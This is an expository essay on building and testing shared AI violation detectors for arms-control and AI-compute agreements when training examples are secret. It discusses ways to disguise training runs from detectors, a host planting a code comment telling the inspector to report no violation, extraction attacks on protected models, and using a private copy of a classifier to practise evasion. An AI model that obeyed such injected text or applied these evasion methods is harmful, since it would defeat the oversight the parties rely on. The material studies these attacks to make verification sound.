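# Training and Testing a Shared Violation Detector When the Examples Are Secret

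## The problem: examples of violations contain secrets

Verification lets each side of an agreement check whether the other is keeping to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states may be unwilling to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since a state that held back alone could be at a disadvantage. But an inspector who can look for violations can also look for other things. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have required on-site inspections, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground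 tests.

A shared violation detector, or inspector, is a proposed way around this difficulty. It is an AI model that both parties trust to examine secret material and report only whether the material breaks an agreed rule. The party under inspection is the host, and the party that relies on the verdict is the inspecting party. In a mutual agreement, each side takes both roles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes one version, in which an AI screens all the code at high-risk organisations and passes on only the findings that bear on compliance, so that human officials never see proprietary details. Scher warns that this could fail if outsiders can't be sure that the right review runs every time, or if the reviewing AI is easy to manipulate, has its own aim of sabotaging the checks, or is bad at the task. Developers train a model for a task like this, and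 test how well it performs, mostly with examples.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree that no AI training run may use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of a model once it exists. Both sides may still do smaller training runs and as much inference as they like. Each side's data centres record power use, network traffic and what each chip did. The inspector reads each side's records and classifies them as "violation" or "no violation".

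Part of the work is plain arithmetic. Let $C$ be all the operations that A's chips could have performed in the period, $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ the operations that B has confirmed as belonging to lawful jobs, and $T$ the cap. If

$$C - \sum_i V_i < T,$$

then A cannot have broken the cap with the chips that B knows about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting, and they explain why the sum may not come out clean. Chips often repeat calculations during training in order to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on chips that really performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Two such jobs leave 10<sup>25</sup> operations without a declared purpose. They could be innocent repetition, or they could be cover for another run. Deciding which, from the records, takes judgement, and that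 is what A and B want the inspector for.

### How a model learns to judge

In machine learning, an example is an item of data with a label, such as a record labeled as coming from a training run or from inference. In the most common kind of training, the model predicts each example's label, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its answers) to reduce the error. After enough examples, the model can usually label new items, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on.

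*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a small working detector for a case very close to that of A and B. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single AI chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran seventeen openly available language models or did 25 jobs unrelated to AI. They used the labelled traces to train a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

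That figure means something only because of how they measured it. A model can score well on examples from its own training simply by having stored them, so developers hold some examples back as a test set and keep them out of training altogether. It also matters where they draw the line. Gargiulo and Kulp had recorded each language model many times over, and a random split would have put near-copies of the same trace on both sides. They split by language model instead, so that the detector always faced models whose traces it had not seen. (A test set also wears out. Once developers have adjusted a model in response to its test score, the test examples have become, in part, training examples.)

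Their next experiment tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For the disguise that was hardest to detect, a detector built only from undisguised traces recognised training 30–74% of the time. Adding traces of the other three disguises raised this to 48–88%. With examples of the hardest disguise itself, from other language models, the detector reached 86–100%. An extra rule, designed around the trace that this disguise leaves, did about as well without such examples. Still, for a detector that learns from data, the most useful examples were recordings of the disguise the violator would use, which a violator also has most reason to hide.

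An inspector can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting lawful activity as a violation. Measuring the miss rate takes examples of violations, and measuring the false-alarm rate takes examples of lawful work. Both take more examples than one might expect. Even if an inspector catches every violation in a test, the test needs about 300 independent violations to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1% (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). That result applies only to violations like those in the test. False alarms need even more care, because nearly all activity is lawful. An inspector that checks a data centre every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would accuse an innocent host about three times a day.

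### Four leaks

So A and B need hundreds of examples, realistic ones, of both kinds. What would they give away by supplying them?

A has records of training runs above the cap from before the agreement, when runs of that size were lawful. These would be excellent training material for the detector, but they would also show B what A is capable of. Daley lists what a monitor could learn while checking such a threshold: how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Reducing the record to something crude, such as a whole site's electricity use, removes only some of this information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detect training by its rhythm, which alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a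 lighter phase in which the chips exchange results. The tempo varies with the size of the model, how the operator divides the work among chips, the connections between them and the hardware, so the same rhythm that identifies training also gives clues to how A trains. Measurements taken at closer range reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the designs and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals.

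Examples of lawful activity are also sensitive, though they look less so than examples of violations. The inspector needs many of them, and because they come from the host's ordinary business, together they describe how its facilities work. Daley notes that even a sequence of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The host must also consider what a rival with better tools may extract from the same stored data in ten years. Examples that include code are more sensitive still. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures the code and parameters of advanced models will be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

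Now suppose B's intelligence service has power readings from a data centre that A never declared, and they show a run well above the cap. These readings would make a realistic example because they come from an actual violation. But if A ever sees them, A can work out which site they came from, on which dates, and perhaps from which vantage point, and then look for the spy or sensor. Here the secret belongs to the inspecting party, so a scheme that protects only the host's data would not protect it. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they find undeclared facilities partly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. The tips are voluntary, so an agency can withhold them to protect its source.

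The last leak comes from testing. Suppose the inspector catches 97 of 100 disguised training runs. A description of the three it missed might not expose anyone's facility or source, but it would show how to break the agreement undetected. Daley wants tests of verification systems that don't produce an evasion manual, and suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel run the sensitive ones and release only conclusions and ranges of uncertainty. That is reasonable, but no panel can change the fact that A and B have the best claim to know how the inspector fails and are also the only parties who could use its failures to cheat. Researchers don't face this problem yet. Gargiulo and Kulp published all their recordings, including 680 of disguised training, which makes sense while no treaty depends on the detector.

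### The dilemma in AI verification

Scher and Thiergart describe a practical form of the same conflict. They doubt that anyone could reliably classify a rival's chip activity from outside measurements such as power draw, because the rival could disguise it, for instance by accepting training that is 20% slower. They propose temporary access to code. The host runs its most common permitted jobs while a visiting official takes measurements and reads the code to confirm what is running. The official can then train a classifier on correctly labelled data from the system under inspection. After the visit, the code stays closed and the classifier needs only the measurements. Without such a visit, they warn, the software, the models and even the chips may differ from anything in the classifier's training data.

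This clever arrangement needs no examples of violations, since the classifier learns what permitted work looks like and flags whatever departs from it. However, somebody from outside has to read the code. Scher and Thiergart concede that this poses privacy and security risks, and that the visit has to be repeated whenever the host makes major changes to its work. They suggest using a neutral party, or officials who live on site with little contact with home. They also doubt that the visitor could be certain of seeing the code that is actually running. Another weakness is that examples of permitted work can be used to measure how often the classifier raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a violation.

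Researchers without such access have to use synthetic data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of the relevant kind, so they generated all their power traces mathematically. They adapted a published model for training workloads but found none for inference in the work they were following, so they built one and chose the strength of its fluctuations themselves. On these traces, their method catches at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They acknowledge the limitation, and without real traces it is hard to say how far that figure would carry over to real data centres.

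### Why real examples are missing

Secrecy is the main reason for the shortage but not the only one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material to peaceful uses, has been short of examples for longer than anyone in AI. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, who trained image-recognition models for this work on computer-generated pictures and tested them on real photographs, give four reasons why relevant data are rare:

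- The IAEA holds real inspection data in confidence, out of reach of most researchers.
- Companies and states regard much of the remaining data as commercially sensitive or as a matter of national security.
- Some records no longer exist in usable form, because file formats became obsolete, the data decayed, or nobody digitised them.
- Some activities have never happened. A technology may be physically possible and a plausible route to a weapon, and yet there is no picture of it because hardly anyone has built it.

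These reasons call for different remedies. Better protection for secrets might persuade an owner to share confidential or sensitive examples, but it can't recover a lost record or supply an example of something nobody has done. The last reason matters a lot for A and B, because nobody has broken the cap on the day it takes effect. Old records show what large training runs look like when the operator has no reason to hide them, but a run that a state has tried hard to conceal may look quite different.

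### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

Even a company that invites outside evaluators in withholds some information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic had invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers worked with internal company data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

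METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible reading, and outsiders cannot check how METR chose between them. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to hand over the full report. In its letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that it continues to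 assess.

A and B would have more to lose than Anthropic and METR, which are not enemies and had no treaty depending on the result. The redactions also limit later assessments, because evidence that must stay hidden cannot be used as an example to train or test the next human or machine assessor.

### Three answers

Proposals for training and testing an inspector despite these problems fall into three groups. A and B could use no real examples, and rely instead on simulated ones and on written rules that a capable AI model applies to secret data. They could train on real data that never leaves its owner. Each side would compute changes to a shared model on its own premises and send only those changes. Or they could put real examples into a sealed system that neither side can look inside, and let out only the finished inspector and its test results.

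## The case for using no real examples: simulation and written rules

An invented example can't expose a real facility or a spy. If A and B could train their inspector without recordings from either side, they would avoid most of the leaks that make examples dangerous, and they could start before they trust each other at all. They could try this in two ways. When physics determines what a violation looks like, developers can simulate as many examples of violations and lawful activity as they need, and the labels are always right because the developers chose what to simulate. When people can put the rule into words, a capable general model can read and apply it, much as a new auditor can apply a regulation without first seeing somebody break it.

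### Simulated warheads

A treaty that limits nuclear warheads needs a way to confirm that an object a state presents as a warhead really is one, without letting anybody look inside. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two established methods. Inspectors can measure a property such as the amount of weapons material, or they can compare the object with a reference item, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Both methods collect secret measurements, so traditional versions need an information barrier, which shows only an agreed result such as yes or no.

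Lyu and colleagues, who work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, are dissatisfied with both the barrier and the reference warhead. States have not agreed on how to build an information barrier, and each side has to trust that the other has hidden nothing in its complicated electronics. As for the reference warhead, the inspecting party can't be sure that it is genuine, its measurements may leak, and it can vouch only for warheads of its own design. Their proposal puts a neural network in its place, trained on simulations:

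1. The host declares its nuclear material, and the inspecting party builds computer models from the declaration while the host supervises.
2. Both sides simulate many inspections of genuine and false warheads. In each one, neutrons from an outside source enter the object and split some of its uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and a grid of detectors counts the neutrons that come out.
3. A plastic plate with 400 holes stands between the object and the detectors. Plastic rods fill 60% of the holes in a random pattern, which varies between simulations. The plate deflects the neutrons and so scrambles the image.
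4. The network learns from the scrambled counts. Each set of counts has the label 1 if the object held enough of the right material for a chain reaction, and 0 if it did not.
5. Both sides seal the finished program. They also prepare and number the rods and detectors together, and make spot checks on them.
6. At a real inspection, the host arranges the rods in a pattern that it keeps to itself. The inspecting party switches on the neutron source and gives the counts to the sealed program, which answers "genuine" or "false".

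The plate has to hide the object's design without hiding whether the amount and grade of its uranium are right. Without the plate, the simulated detectors show a round object, and somebody who also knew the properties of the neutron source could work back towards the design. The plate makes the image change whenever the pattern of rods changes, but the share of filled holes stays the same, so the plate weakens the signal by about the same amount every time. An object with too little uranium, or uranium of the wrong grade, sends noticeably fewer neutrons through any pattern, and the network can learn that difference.

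The detector contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so it needs no electronics in which someone might hide a back door. But the last step, running the network, still requires a computer, which could also have hidden functions.

### Gaps in the warhead study

All of Lyu and colleagues' results come from simulation, and they give no error rate. They describe how to train the network and check it on a separate test set, but they show only a handful of simulated detector images in which genuine and false warheads look different. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* reported that the researchers had generated millions of virtual components and reached extremely high accuracy, but neither claim is in Lyu and colleagues' paper. They also don't compare the network with a much simpler method, such as counting all the neutrons and applying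 a cut-off, which might separate many of their false warheads from the genuine ones just as well.

They also hope that repetition will make cheating almost impossible. They compare this to a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door at the far end. Someone who claims to know the password enters from either side, and a sceptic then calls out the side on which they must return. Without the password they can obey only half the time, so the chance of passing 16 rounds by luck is 1 in 2<sup>16</sup>, or 1 in 65,536. That calculation assumes the rounds are independent. A false warhead that passes because the network responds wrongly to one of its properties may well pass again with the next plate, in which case 16 rounds prove little more than one.

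A harder problem is that a realistic simulated warhead is itself a weapon design. Lyu and colleagues show results for a simplified warhead that other researchers published decades ago. They say they also used other designs that they cannot disclose, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the work. In a joint simulation between rivals, the host would have to either supply accurate designs, which would give away the secret before the first measurement, or supply generic ones, which might not teach the network what the host's real warheads look like. The host might also declare its material falsely, and then the network would learn from the wrong simulations. The Star lists three hurdles for the project: training and testing with sensitive data, convincing China's military leaders that the system won't leak, and persuading other countries to adopt it. It reports that the researchers have cleared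 only the first.

Lyu and colleagues' partial answer is that the network should not depend on the design at all. To check this, they added loose pieces of material to the validation examples, with the same quantity and grade of uranium as a warhead but a quite different shape. The network is supposed to call these genuine, and they take this as evidence that it responds to the material and carries no information about the design. That is a sensible test of secrecy, but it means the inspector confirms the material and not that the object is a warhead. A host could hand over loose uranium, have it certified as a warhead, and keep the warhead. This may not matter if a treaty limits the amount of weapons material, but it matters a great deal if the treaty limits the number of weapons.

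### Simulated nuclear tests

A second nuclear study, *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the error rates missing from the first. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force, but most nuclear-armed states observe voluntary bans. They mostly interpret the treaty as permitting experiments with plutonium and explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. The study recounts that in 2019 the United States accused Russia, and possibly China, of exceeding this limit in tests too small for the worldwide monitoring network to detect reliably. Such tests usually take place underground inside a steel vessel, which then holds the radioactive debris. Inspectors could visit months later and measure the gamma rays coming through the vessel's wall.

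The difficulty is that the gamma rays depend on several things the host knows and the inspectors don't. Each product of nuclear fission emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. Let $R_i$ be the strength of one such signal from product $i$, divided by the strength of a signal from the remaining plutonium. In simplified form,

$$R_i = k_i \, S_i \, D_i(t) \left( b_i + c_i \frac{Y}{m} \right),$$

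where $Y$ is the energy that the test released (its yield), $m$ the mass of plutonium, $t$ the time since the test, $S_i$ the effect of shielding, $D_i$ the effect of radioactive decay, and $b_i$ the amount of the product that was present beforehand. The constants $k_i$ and $c_i$ are known physics. If the inspectors knew everything else, they could calculate the yield from a single ratio. They don't, but the products decay at different speeds and their gamma rays penetrate steel differently, so many ratios together hold information that one does not. A model can learn to use the combination.

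De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated 1.32 million different situations, covering every combination of 1,000 yields, 11 delays between test and inspection, 6 thicknesses of steel, 10 masses of plutonium and 2 arrangements of the plutonium before the test. They simulated each situation with 5 measuring times and made 10 copies of each result with different random noise, for a total of 66 million simulated measurements. From each measurement they calculated 82 ratios. They kept the noisy copies of each measurement together when they divided the data for training and testing. The most accurate of six methods was gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

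For a limit equivalent to 1 kg of TNT, the model was right more than 95% of the time, even on tests within 100 g of the limit. Errors cluster near whatever limit the parties choose. With a limit of 10 kg, the model passed 2% of tests that released 13 kg and wrongly reported 13% of those that released 9 kg. A second version estimated the yield, with an average error of 12.4%. These figures apply to measurements taken between a month and a year after the test.

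### How much an answer discloses

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues point out that the version that estimates the yield gives the inspecting party more information than a limit requires, which could be a problem if the host regards the yield as secret. About 80% of their estimates lie between 16.5% too low and 19.7% too high. Bands of that width divide the range they studied, from 1 g to 100 kg, into about 32 levels. Picking out one of 32 levels takes five yes-or-no answers at different limits, so one estimate discloses roughly as much as five such answers. The parties therefore have to fix the limit in advance, because an inspecting party that could change it and ask again would soon have the estimate anyway.

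The restriction also fails if the inspecting party keeps the measurement. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest making the models and simulated data openly available and archiving real measurements for further study, which would help other scientists check the method. But anyone with both the archived measurement and the simulations could train the version that estimates the yield. The yes-or-no answer protects the host only if the gamma-ray measurement stays behind an information barrier along with the model.

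The study tests whether the host could improve the verdict by disclosing a little more, giving the model one extra fact at a time. Knowing the time since the test improves accuracy at low yields, and knowing the mass of plutonium improves it at high yields. Knowing the shielding brings no clear gain. The paper reports these gains as curves, with no single figure for their size. A model that relies on a disclosed fact does worse than the basic model when the fact is wrong, which is a risk because the host supplies it. Satellite pictures of preparations at the site could narrow down the test date without the host's help.

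In a related experiment, De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues trained some models on a narrow range of circumstances and others on a wide range. The narrowly trained models did badly when tested outside their range. Within that range, the widely trained models did about as well as the narrowly trained ones, except at high yields, where a narrower range of plutonium mass helped. It is therefore safer to simulate a wide range of circumstances and ask the host for little information.

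De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues don't expect measurements from real tests to become available for training, but if any do, they propose using even a small number to adjust the model. For now, their percentages measure how well a model recovers what a simulator put in. They don't measure how well synthetic training carries over to real data.

### A limit on communication between chips

A and B can't simulate a concealed AI training run with the same confidence, because what it looks like depends on programmers' choices. Still, some features of training are hard to avoid, and Scher and Thiergart show how one could yield a rule that needs no recording of a violation.

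Large training runs usually spread the work over many groups of chips. In one common arrangement, each group holds a copy of the model, and after every batch of data the groups exchange corrections to all of its parameters. Scher and Thiergart calculate this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per correction, a group of 128 chips must send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. The same group running the finished model for users needs to take in only about 85 kilobytes of text per second, about 1.5 million times less.

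That gap leaves room for a limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that newer methods, which compress the corrections about a hundredfold and exchange them about a hundred times less often, lower the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest an illustrative cap of 0.125 megabytes per second between groups, which would slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold while leaving enough capacity for inference. An inspector could check the cap by reading traffic meters. They stress that their figures are rough and don't account for future methods. Unlike uranium's response to neutrons, which no state can change, the amount of communication that training requires could fall once a treaty gives programmers a reason to reduce it.

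### Reading the rule

Violations of many rules have no physical signature. The rule "Do not use this model to design weapons" concerns the meaning of what people and machines write, and physical measurements may not distinguish a request that breaks it from one that doesn't. Until recently, developers used examples to train classifiers to make such distinctions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy used to label its thousands of training texts, and has to infer it from what the unsafe ones have in common.

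The model that OpenAI released under that name instead takes two inputs, a written policy and a text to judge, then reasons about how the policy applies and gives a decision. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach especially when developers lack enough samples to train a good classifier, as A and B do. It would also let them amend their treaty without collecting examples of the new offence.

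This method still relies on some examples. OpenAI developed it by rewarding a model when its decisions matched those of human experts, and the model had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. But those examples can concern other rules and come from material that nobody needs to protect. A general model trained on a lot of public code can already recognize a program for training AI. If the inspector can read a job's logs and the code that is really running, it has far more information than a detector that measures only electricity use, and it depends less on having been trained on examples of the same disguise.

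OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests how well models apply written rules. Each model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every judgement was right. The larger of the two released models succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 32.5% for the model that OpenAI had adapted to make the safeguard model. An internal version reached 52.2%. The scoring is strict and all of these models are over a year old, but OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy.

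More recent papers identify some of what makes this difficult. *LPG* (2026), which presents a faster model of this type, explains that the work shifts to reasoning, because the model must read a policy that may be long, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests three skills separately: understanding single rules, working out how rules affect one another, and adapting to unfamiliar sets of rules. Ten leading general models and five specialised ones were "far from reliable" and struggled most with rules that depend on each other and with concepts the policy newly defined.

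Treaties often contain exceptions and cross-references. Suppose A and B's agreement counts a run together with any earlier run it continues, unless the earlier model was public, and defines "continues" and "public" in an annex. The inspector would have to combine the rule, the exception and the definitions correctly before it could compare the total with the cap. A and B could reduce the problem by drafting simpler rules, and could leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

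The host also writes much of the material that the inspector reads, so it could hide a sentence in a code comment telling the inspector to report no violation. OpenAI ran a related test, in which a user's message tries to make the model output "access granted" against its instructions. The larger released model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which is not how it recommends using them, so the rates for classification could be different. The results still give A and B reason not to assume that a model skilled at applying a policy will also resist manipulation.

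### A model as trusted intermediary

An inspector that reads rules still has to read the host's secrets, so the parties need to know that it will reveal only the verdict. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using the model as a trusted third party. For example, two people who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth can each tell a mutual friend, who announces only the answer. Cryptography can replace the friend in a case this simple, but it becomes impractical when the question is loosely defined and the data are large and untidy. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model could act as the friend in those harder cases.

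The parties agree in advance on the model, its instruction, and the permitted inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples resembles A and B's problem. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its code. They agree on a model and a question. The model examines the code and the database, and the system allows it to output only "YES" or "NO". Both sides have approved the question, so the regulator can't use the arrangement to ask about anything else.

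Shumailov and colleagues require that the model keep no memory of what it has seen, that the system control what goes in and comes out in a way every party can check, and that the model be both trustworthy and good enough for the task. They regard all three requirements as only partly achievable at present. Because the inspector forgets every inspection, it can't learn from the real violations it finds. For A and B, the host must also submit its records from the beginning each time the inspector checks a run that lasts for months.

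The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proof. Shumailov and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, because an instruction in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function that could be proved correct. They also assume that someone has already vetted the model for backdoors and tested its competence. Two rivals would have to do both themselves.

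An experiment in the same paper shows how a written rule can go wrong. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of the time, a thousand random networks of coloured points and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. But the instruction said the colours were numbered 1 to 3, while its example used 0, 1 and 2. A model that took the first statement literally would have had grounds to reject correct colourings, so the instruction may have caused some of the failures. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often at writing a program to do the check, and they suggest combining models with conventional computing.

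In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the idea but called it "still mostly science fiction today". He observed that the parties can audit an AI model's work and then delete the model, whereas a human intermediary knows the secrets forever.

Eighteen months later, Duddu and He (2026) described a working prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They write that Shumailov and colleagues had left out the concrete details, and they supply them for three small language models running in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it ran. One task was to answer questions about a document without revealing certain words in it. The enclave alone did not keep those words secret. Questions designed to extract them succeeded 57–100% of the time against unprotected models. Duddu and He then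 trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers. With these changes, about 1% of answers repeated protected words, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell.

The figures for subtler leaks, such as paraphrases, are also low, at 1–3%. But the model that checked answers for these leaks was the same type as the one that had removed them, so both may have missed the same leaks. The documents were also encyclopedia passages, not weapons records. An inspector that can answer only "violation" or "no violation" can leak much less than one that writes sentences. But it can't explain its answer, and A and B will want an explanation the first time it accuses one of them.

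### Inference classifiers and the Evaluations Bot

Scher and Thiergart apply a similar idea to an agreement about how states may use their AI models. Country X develops a classifier, and country Y runs it on every input and output of Y's models. Y can check that the classifier sends X only "permitted" or "not permitted". Companies already run comparable filters on their chatbots. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that a version for treaties would take one or two years to develop and add less than 10% to the cost of running a model.

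The wording of a rule greatly affects how hard it is to enforce. Scher and Thiergart expect "no inputs or outputs about cybersecurity" to be easier to enforce than "none used for offensive cyber operations". The text itself shows whether it is about cybersecurity, but whether it will be used for an attack depends on the user's purpose, and an engineer repairing a weakness may ask the same question as an intruder exploiting it. Public examples are enough to teach a model to recognize the subject of cybersecurity, whereas states tend to keep examples of real offensive operations secret. The broader rule therefore reduces the need for secret examples, but it does so by forbidding a lot of harmless and useful work, and the parties may not accept that.

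Such a classifier could also be useful even if it missed most forbidden queries, they argue, because a serious violation would take many queries and detecting one would be enough. If it missed 90% of forbidden queries at random, a project that needed 100 of them would escape detection about once in 38,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the misses are random. A state that found a way of phrasing queries that the classifier always passed could use it a hundred times without being detected.

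Someone then has to review the queries the classifier flags, since some will be false alarms. Scher and Thiergart suggest a multinational committee working in isolation, but admit that it may be hard to design a check that doesn't leak. They also see ensuring that every query passes through the classifier as a major hurdle.

Their "Evaluations Bot" would have the more demanding job of testing what another country's AI models can do. This involves repeated experiments with direct access to the model, which neither country would willingly give the other's officials. The two countries would therefore build an AI system together and let it run the tests in a data centre that both trust. Because both helped design the bot, each could have some confidence that it is competent and contains no backdoor. It needs no collection of past violations, since it produces its own evidence by experimenting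 on the model. Scher and Thiergart thought that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist manipulation better than models did at the time.

### What to test it on

These arguments apply only to training. An inspector trained without real examples could still fail on real violations, so A and B will not rely on it for their security without a test. But that test needs only about 300 violations, far fewer than the tens of thousands of samples used to train the classifiers that beat OpenAI's rule-reading model.

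The two sides also don't have to share those examples. Schneier points out that each party can take a copy of the model into its own laboratory and test it as often as it likes. The inspecting party, B, worries most about misses, so it can run its copy on records of its own large training runs and on whatever its intelligence service has learned about A. The host, A, worries most about false alarms and can run its copy on its own lawful work.

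Invented cases can supplement these private tests. The parties could write an imaginary treaty with definitions and exceptions as awkward as the real one's, make up records that comply with it or break it, and publish everything. This would measure whether the model can follow complicated rules, which is where *SafePyramid* found the greatest weakness. It would be a weaker test of whether the model recognises a real violation that a capable state has worked hard to hide.

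If A can test the model privately, A can also use its copy to practise cheating. A can disguise a forbidden run in many ways, put each version through the model, and use one that passes. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart want to hide their classifier from the country that runs it, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it efficient to prepare deceptive inputs in advance. But a party that can't examine the model can't test it as Schneier proposes, and has less reason to trust it. In a mutual agreement each side is both host and inspecting party, so A and B can't solve this problem by giving the model to one role and withholding it from the other.

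Another weakness of private tests is that each side learns only its own results. B's training runs show how the inspector performs on B's chips and software, which may differ from A's. If B finds that the inspector misses a certain kind of violation, it may keep quiet and exploit the gap. If B wants the gap closed, it has to convince A that the failure is real, which is difficult without showing A the example.

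## The case for training on real data that stays with its owner

Federated learning could let B close a gap in the inspector without showing A the recording that exposed it. B would train the shared model on its own computers and send only the resulting changes, called updates.

Real data have an advantage over simulation because A's records come from its actual chips, software and working habits, which a simulator would have to guess. A also has a huge record of lawful activity and can train on all of it at home, which should reduce false alarms. When A replaces its chips, it can retrain the inspector on the new ones without the kind of visit that Scher and Thiergart propose. B, the inspecting party, could likewise have its intelligence service train on secret readings from an undeclared data centre without handing them over. Each side could even run small, lawful training jobs on its own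 chips, disguise them as inference, and train the inspector on the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector improved most when it had examples of the disguise it faced, and a state would be reluctant to give a rival such examples in any other way.

### Federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, describe how it might work in nuclear inspection:

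1. A coordinator sends every party the same starting model.
2. Each party trains its copy on its own examples.
3. Each party sends back its update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the starting model.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The parties receive the new model and start again, usually for many rounds.

The average normally gives more weight to parties with more examples. If party $k$ has $n_k$ examples and its copy ends the round with parameters $w_k$, the new model is

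$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k.$$

For example, if a parameter starts at 10, and A's training moves it to 13 and B's to 15, then A's update is 3 and B's is 5. If A trained on 300 examples and B on 100, the new value, weighted by the number of examples, is (300 × 13 + 100 × 15) / 400 = 13.5. With equal weights, it is 14.

Weighting each copy by its number of training examples, as is usual, could be a serious mistake for a violation detector. Suppose A trains on 20,000 lawful records and B on 20 intelligence readings of a violation. B's copy would then make up 0.1% of the average, and the inspector would hardly learn from B's readings. A and B would have to agree on other weights in advance. With equal weights, they also wouldn't have to declare how many examples they have, which helps because B may not want A to know how many violations it has recorded.

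In one simulated test, federated training came close to matching a model trained on pooled data. Archibald, Malviya Thakur and colleagues, in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning for Advanced Scientific Ecosystems*, tested a system designed to link US government laboratories. They simulated measurements of how materials scatter X-rays or neutrons, divided them among six databases that each covered a different part of the range, and trained a model to remove blur and noise from them. Federated training cut the error to about a third of that from the best single database, and came within about 1% of a model trained on all the data together. Part of the gain over a single database must come from having six times as much data, but more data is also what A and B want from the arrangement.

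After each round, the coordinator in this system selects the parameters with the lowest error and sends them to every site, instead of averaging the parameters from all sites. Laboratories of the same government may accept that, but if the sites belonged to rivals, one rival would regularly receive a complete copy of a model that another had just trained on its own secrets.

### Masks that cancel

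An update is computed from the data, so somebody who reads it may be able to recover some of that data. Secure aggregation adds up the updates without showing the coordinator any individual one.

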